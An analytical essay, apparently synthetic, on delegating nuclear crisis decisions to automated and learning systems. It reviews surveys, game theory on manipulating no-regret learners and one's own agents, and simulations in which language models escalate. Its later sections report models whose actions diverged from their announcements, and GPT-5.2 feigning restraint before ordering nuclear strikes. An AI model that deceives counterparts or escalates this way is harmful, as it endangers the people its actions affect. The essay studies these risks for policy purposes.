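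The MPs' comparison of the two threats is more trustworthy than it might seem. Each of the 117 MPs considered both threats, which makes small differences easier to detect in a sample of that size. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research which found that such designs give similar answers to those in which each person sees only one version. Any wish to appear consistent would also have made the MPs' answers to the two threats more alike. But a real government would face only one threat, without the other to compare it with.

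### How the emphasis changed

The May 2025 version had a broader subject, and its first finding was that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, worked better than vague ones. In Study 1, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the vague warning and 45% after an explicit threat. According to the abstract of that version, AI gave nuclear threats an advantage "in a limited set of circumstances". The January 2026 journal article focused on automation and moved the vague warning to a footnote and an appendix.

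This change makes automation appear to have fewer drawbacks for the state that adopts it. The automated threat didn't significantly increase support for military spending compared with an explicit threat from Putin himself. But both explicit threats significantly increased that support compared with the vague warning, and they also made people more afraid of Russia and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz noted in 2025 that the vague warning may be the more realistic comparison, because leaders are often reluctant to make explicit threats. A leader who switched from vague warnings to an automated threat would therefore gain more credibility than the journal article's main comparison suggests, but would also provoke more rearmament.

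In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz lead with the alarming result that automation made Russia's threats more credible and more effective. They mention only later that MPs didn't find the automated threats more credible. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also say that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to expect a nuclear launch, while the journal article gives 12.3 for Study 1. The higher figure may come from Study 2, since they describe a sample of more than 1,000 citizens.

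The August article discusses bluffing in much more detail. Schwartz and Horowitz think recent progress in AI has at least made claims of automation technically plausible. They also expect governments to build up track records, so that one caught lying will find it harder to convince anyone later and an honest one will find it easier.

They write that their results suggest a rival will think harder about backing down if it sees just a reasonable chance that the system exists. Deterrence theory supports this inference, because a small chance of disaster can be enough to deter, but the experiments don't, because every participant who read about the automated threat also read that the system was on.

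Their policy advice has also grown more specific. In 2025 they suggested that leaders facing nuclear threats might declare in advance that they would not give in. In August 2026 they recommended threatening sanctions against any state that builds an automated launch system, making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike, and rehearsing NATO's response in wargames. These measures may be sensible, but the experiments did not include any of them.

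### Other surveys and experiments

No one seems to have published a replication. Most related research is about other questions, such as whether AI makes war more likely or whether people approve of their own country's autonomous weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 survey of 85 experts, a large majority of whom thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey the Institute for Security and Technology completed in July 2026, 72% of respondents ranked hostile misuse of AI among the top three threats to American national security. People can hold either view without believing that a rival's machine would carry out its threat.

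The closest earlier work is *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which starts from the idea that security professionals may judge an algorithm's actions differently from a person's. Lin-Greenberg presented survey experiments on American practitioners in the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*. Both a rival's use of AI and their own side's significantly affected the practitioners' decisions in a crisis. These results are good reason to think that experts react to a rival's automation, but they concern AI in military forces generally, and a rival can use AI without giving up its power to back down.

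CSIS's 2023 crisis games came closer to reproducing real uncertainty about a rival's AI. But the rival in these games used AI across its whole national security establishment, so the games couldn't isolate the effect of an automated launch decision.

Research on public attitudes has also covered few countries and situations. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that experiments on support for these weapons focus almost entirely on Americans and often use terrorist targets, which may inflate approval. People who approve of a drone strike on terrorists may react quite differently when they are the target of an automated threat from Russia.

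No study has yet directly tested automated conventional threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that their results may carry over to such threats, but leave the question to future research. Automation could matter less for conventional threats because leaders have less reason to hesitate before firing a conventional missile, which makes the threat more believable even without automation. It could also matter more, because a government could more easily demonstrate a conventional system by letting it fire at an unmanned target. An experiment could keep the invasion of Estonia and replace the nuclear threat with the threat of a conventional strike on a British air base.

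## Learning systems as delegates

A fixed rule deters because the rival cannot change it. A learning system adjusts to its experience, much of which the rival controls, so a rival that stands firm often enough can train the system to give way.

### Teaching a machine to yield

Suppose state A delegates its choice in the base crisis game to a simple learner and faces state B repeatedly in similar disputes. The learner uses exponential weights, a standard method that Hartline reviews in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). After each encounter, it calculates the payoffs that standing and yielding would each have given against B's actual move, and shifts weight towards the better action. Here, an advantage of 14 points, the full spread between the best and worst payoffs, doubles an action's relative weight. The payoffs and the figures derived from them are illustrative.

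B always stands, so the learner earns 1 by yielding and −10 by standing. Because of this gap of 11, each encounter multiplies the learner's relative weight on yielding by 2^(11/14), or about 1.72. A learner that stands 50% of the time in the first encounter therefore stands with probability 1/(1 + 1.72), or 37%, in the second. The table also shows a learner that initially stands 95% of the time.

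| Encounter | Stands, if it starts at 50% | Stands, if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 37% | 92% |
| 3 | 25% | 86% |
| 5 | 10% | 68% |
| 8 | 2% | 30% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 5% |

B could instead always yield, but the learner would then gain only 1 point by standing firm. One encounter with a firm rival therefore cancels the effect of eleven encounters with a yielding one.

B also suffers in every clash it uses to train A's learner. Training the balanced learner takes about 1.5 clashes on average, and B does not get ahead of its no-commitment benchmark of 2.83 per encounter until the 19th encounter. The stubborn learner takes about six clashes to train, and B does not get ahead until the 72nd encounter. A learner that starts out tough is therefore partly committed, but a fixed rule is better still for A, because B would get −10 from every clash and never get ahead.

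Two states will not fight 19 wars over the same island, so this kind of training is a danger mainly in small encounters. If a clash meant a rammed patrol boat, with a payoff of −1 to each side instead of −10, B would be ahead of the benchmark for that milder game by the seventh encounter with the balanced learner. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, expects militaries to use AI soon for combat decisions at the lower levels of escalation, where encounters are frequent. It is unknown whether a system that had learned to give way over patrol boats would also give way over a city.

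### What the theory guarantees the rival

Exponential weights is one of many "no-regret" methods. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner does about as well on average as if it had always played the best single action against the rival's actual moves. This seems like a sensible requirement for a delegate.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a player facing any no-regret learner can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing first and letting the other side respond. In the base game, that value is 4. By installing such a learner, A gives B the first-mover advantage that A wanted from delegation.

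If the learner has only two actions, the rival can't get more than its Stackelberg value. With three actions it sometimes can, and a real military delegate would have far more than three. In one example game, the rival can get no more than 0 per round from any fixed strategy. It instead plays one action for the first half of the rounds, which gives one of the learner's options a terrible record. Then it switches to another action, and that option becomes the learner's best reply. The learner judges options by their whole history, so it avoids this one almost to the end, and the rival averages about 1 per round.

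A stricter kind of learner prevents this trick. As Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it chose each action, so old results don't hide a change in the rival's behaviour. Such a learner has no "swap regret", and the rival can't get more than its Stackelberg value. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that any no-regret learner with this protection must also have no swap regret. Allies would need a stronger guarantee. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which a rival manipulates two such learners jointly.

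Computer scientists call the stricter learners "non-manipulable", which could mislead a defence ministry. The term means only that the rival gets no more than its Stackelberg value, which in the base game is already the best payoff B can get.

### Lying to one's own machine

The owner of a learning agent can also manipulate it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who tell their agents what they want and then let the agents play each other repeatedly. Although each agent tries to do well for its owner, an owner can often gain by misreporting what they want, because what one agent does changes what the other learns.

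Their market example has the same structure as the one in which firms pay output bonuses. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and if both owners tell their agents the true cost, each owner earns 1/36. If one owner tells its agent the cost is 3/8, that agent overproduces, the other agent learns to cut back, and the dishonest owner earns 1/32. When both lie, each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50, 28% less than if both were honest. The false cost raises output as the bonus does, and Fershtman and Judd's owners lose the same share.

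A bonus works only if the rival's manager knows about it, but here the other agent never sees the false report and learns instead from the behaviour the report produces. Repeated interaction can therefore partly substitute for observability, and a government facing a learning machine might not need to reveal its own instructions.

Both owners can lie and end up no worse off than if they had been honest. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, an owner whose best action is the same whatever the rival does earns 2 by being honest. If both owners lie, both do better, earning close to 3 and 4. In games like matching pennies, each owner can gain if only that owner lies, but in equilibrium both earn what they would have earned by being honest.

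Their theorems don't cover Chicken, because they apply only to games in which the agents' learning leads to a single predictable result. Misreporting payoffs to one's own machine still works in Chicken, though. A's leaders could tell their machine that conceding is worth less than −10, when its illustrative value is 1. Under the reported payoffs, standing is better whatever B does, so the machine won't learn to concede however firm B is. The lie has to exceed 11 points, the same threshold as for a general's extra taste for fighting. If B's leaders tell their machine the same thing, both machines learn to stand and every encounter ends at −10.

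Safety limits can create another reason to lie. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proves that the most an owner can gain by misreporting to an agent is the difference in payoff between the agent's response to an honest report and the best response any report could produce. Suppose a bidding agent may offer at most 40% of the value its owner reports, and the best bid is 50% of the true value. The owner can get that bid by overstating the value by 25%. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and inflated reports beat honest ones on every model. Commanders who found a military system too restrained could likewise overstate the threat. But a system that rates every loss as a catastrophe may also respond to weaker evidence of an attack, causing more false triggers.

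### What happened with pricing software

Firms have delegated pricing to learning systems for years, so markets offer some evidence of what happens when both sides' delegates learn. Calvano and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2020. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts their finding that Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, can arrive at prices above the competitive level.

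Later evidence from real markets gives this some support. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in local markets with only two competing firms. Margins rose once both firms used pricing software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues have studied the same question with language models. The effect may be fragile, however. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting.

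The kind of algorithm also matters. Hartline notes that the standard no-regret methods lead to competitive outcomes, while some other learning algorithms reach high prices, either by learning to respond to price cuts with their own or through statistical mistakes.

For two states, the equivalent of a high price would be mutual restraint, with both yielding and getting 3 each. Learning delegates might conceivably reach this outcome without a treaty. But pricing programs learn what happens after a price cut by trying it, and the harm is small, such as a bad week of petrol sales. Delegates that learned the same way in the base game would have to go through a war.

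### Language models in simulated crises

Language models learn differently because their weights normally stay fixed while they are in use. But their input for each decision includes the record of earlier moves, so a rival can still influence them.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The models they tested are now well out of date. In February 2026 Payne published a much more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies now have newer models.

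Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose a real one, which didn't have to match, without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Gemini's actions matched its announcements about half the time, and the other two models' actions did so nearly three quarters of the time. Claude's record depended on the stakes. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adapt.

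In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, and about three quarters of the games reached threats of a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose drastic nuclear options short of all-out war, and accidents built into the simulation escalated them. Payne had given nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side responsible was told that it was a mistake.

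The language models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. The simple learner does the opposite in the base game. Toughness gained the models little, although refusing to concede might seem ideal in a tough delegate. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time once tactical weapons were in use.

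The scoring explains some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. That rewards a player for going one step beyond its opponent, whereas Chicken punishes both players if neither backs down. The models also couldn't bind themselves, so the simulation tested bluffing and reputation between players who were free to change their minds, rather than commitment in Schelling's sense.

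The most worrying result for anyone considering delegation is how GPT-5.2's behavior changed under a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a time limit and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. In one deadline game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing that reputation. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed, and that 21 games is a small sample.

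In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a much simpler game 320 times with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, all of which now have successors. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Attacking alone is the best outcome and being attacked while doing nothing is the worst, which makes each period a prisoner's dilemma. In all but one version of the game, the models weren't told that it would stop after ten periods.

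| Version (80 games each) | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, told there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, Sonnet never went to war, while the other three models did so in 52 of their 60 games. When the number of periods was the only fact added to the prompt, Sonnet went to war in all 20 of its games. This shift is consistent with rational play, since a known final period is a textbook reason for cooperation to collapse.

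With messages, cases in which both players attacked at once fell from 27 to 7, but cases in which one attacked while the other did nothing barely changed, going from 25 to 27. The messages seem to have calmed pairs in which each player might have attacked out of fear, without protecting a peaceful player from one that intended to attack anyway.

### When delegation helped people cooperate

Experiments with people seem to point the other way. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) put participants, mostly university students, in groups of six. Each participant had 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, they lost it all with 90% probability.

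When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person chose one of five simple programs to play instead, 13 of 15 did, and when each person set up a program of their own, 7 of 8 did. The samples are small, so even if delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would turn up about one time in six.

Participants couldn't change their program after the game started. Domingos and colleagues think this made them consider the final result from the beginning, and that acting through a program also reduced the fear of betrayal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this and related work, describes delegation in such games as a behavioural commitment that stops people from reacting emotionally to what others do during the game. This is Schelling's mechanism, but people who commit to contributing use it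 to guard against their own later temptation to stop, rather than to try to exploit a rival's fear, as a state does when it commits to standing firm in Chicken.

In the collective-risk game, a player does have a chance to exploit the others by committing to pay nothing. The remaining five can still save the fund by paying 24 each instead of 20, which leaves them with 16 each and the free rider with 40. But participants didn't tell one another which program they had picked, so nobody could pressure the others by showing them a selfish one. If they had seen each other's choices, more of them might have pledged to contribute, or more might have tried to be the first to commit to paying nothing.

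The programs followed fixed rules, such as "always pay 2" or "pay when the others have fallen short", and none of them learned during the game. The results therefore provide no evidence about learning systems, though they support commitment through simple rules. Even so, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

### Can such a system commit anyone to anything?

A commitment works only if its owner can't escape it when they want to. A leader who delegates to a language model could escape by editing the prompt. If mentioning the number of periods can take Sonnet from peace to war in every game, adding a sentence about the value of restraint might do the reverse in a crisis, which would let leaders override the delegate. Installing a newer version would also replace the delegate, and what the rival had learned from earlier crises might no longer apply.

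The rival may also have some influence over the prompt. Unlike a tripwire, a language model might have to read diplomatic messages, and it would treat a deadline or a peace offer as part of the situation. A rival that knew how GPT-5.2 behaved under deadlines would avoid setting one.

To prevent all this, a government could freeze the model, lock the prompt and restrict what the system reads. The system would then follow a fixed rule again, but nobody, including the government, could read it. The government could run the system through simulated crises to find out what the rule was. About 300 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 1%, but only for crises like the simulated ones. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaved in other games.

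An unpredictable delegate can still deter, because even a small chance of disaster may be enough to make a rival hold back. For example, a delegate might respond to defiance 17% of the time in one kind of crisis and always in another. These are GPT-5.2's two rates of tactical nuclear use, used here only as an illustration. With the illustrative payoffs, both rates are above the 1 in 14 that deters an ordinary challenger. In the base game, B's critical risk is 21%, so the delegate would make B yield only in the second kind of crisis.

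The harder requirement is that the rival must be safe if it complies. In Chupilkin's basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either side had done anything to provoke the other. That game rewards striking first, so the same models might attack less often in one that doesn't. But a rival facing a delegate with this record would have little reason to hold back, since doing so might not prevent an attack.

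A government might let a learned system judge only whether an attack had taken place, and leave the response to a fixed rule. A rival could then no longer train the response, but it could still try to train the judgement. For example, it could move troops up to the border every spring until the system stopped treating the movements as a warning.
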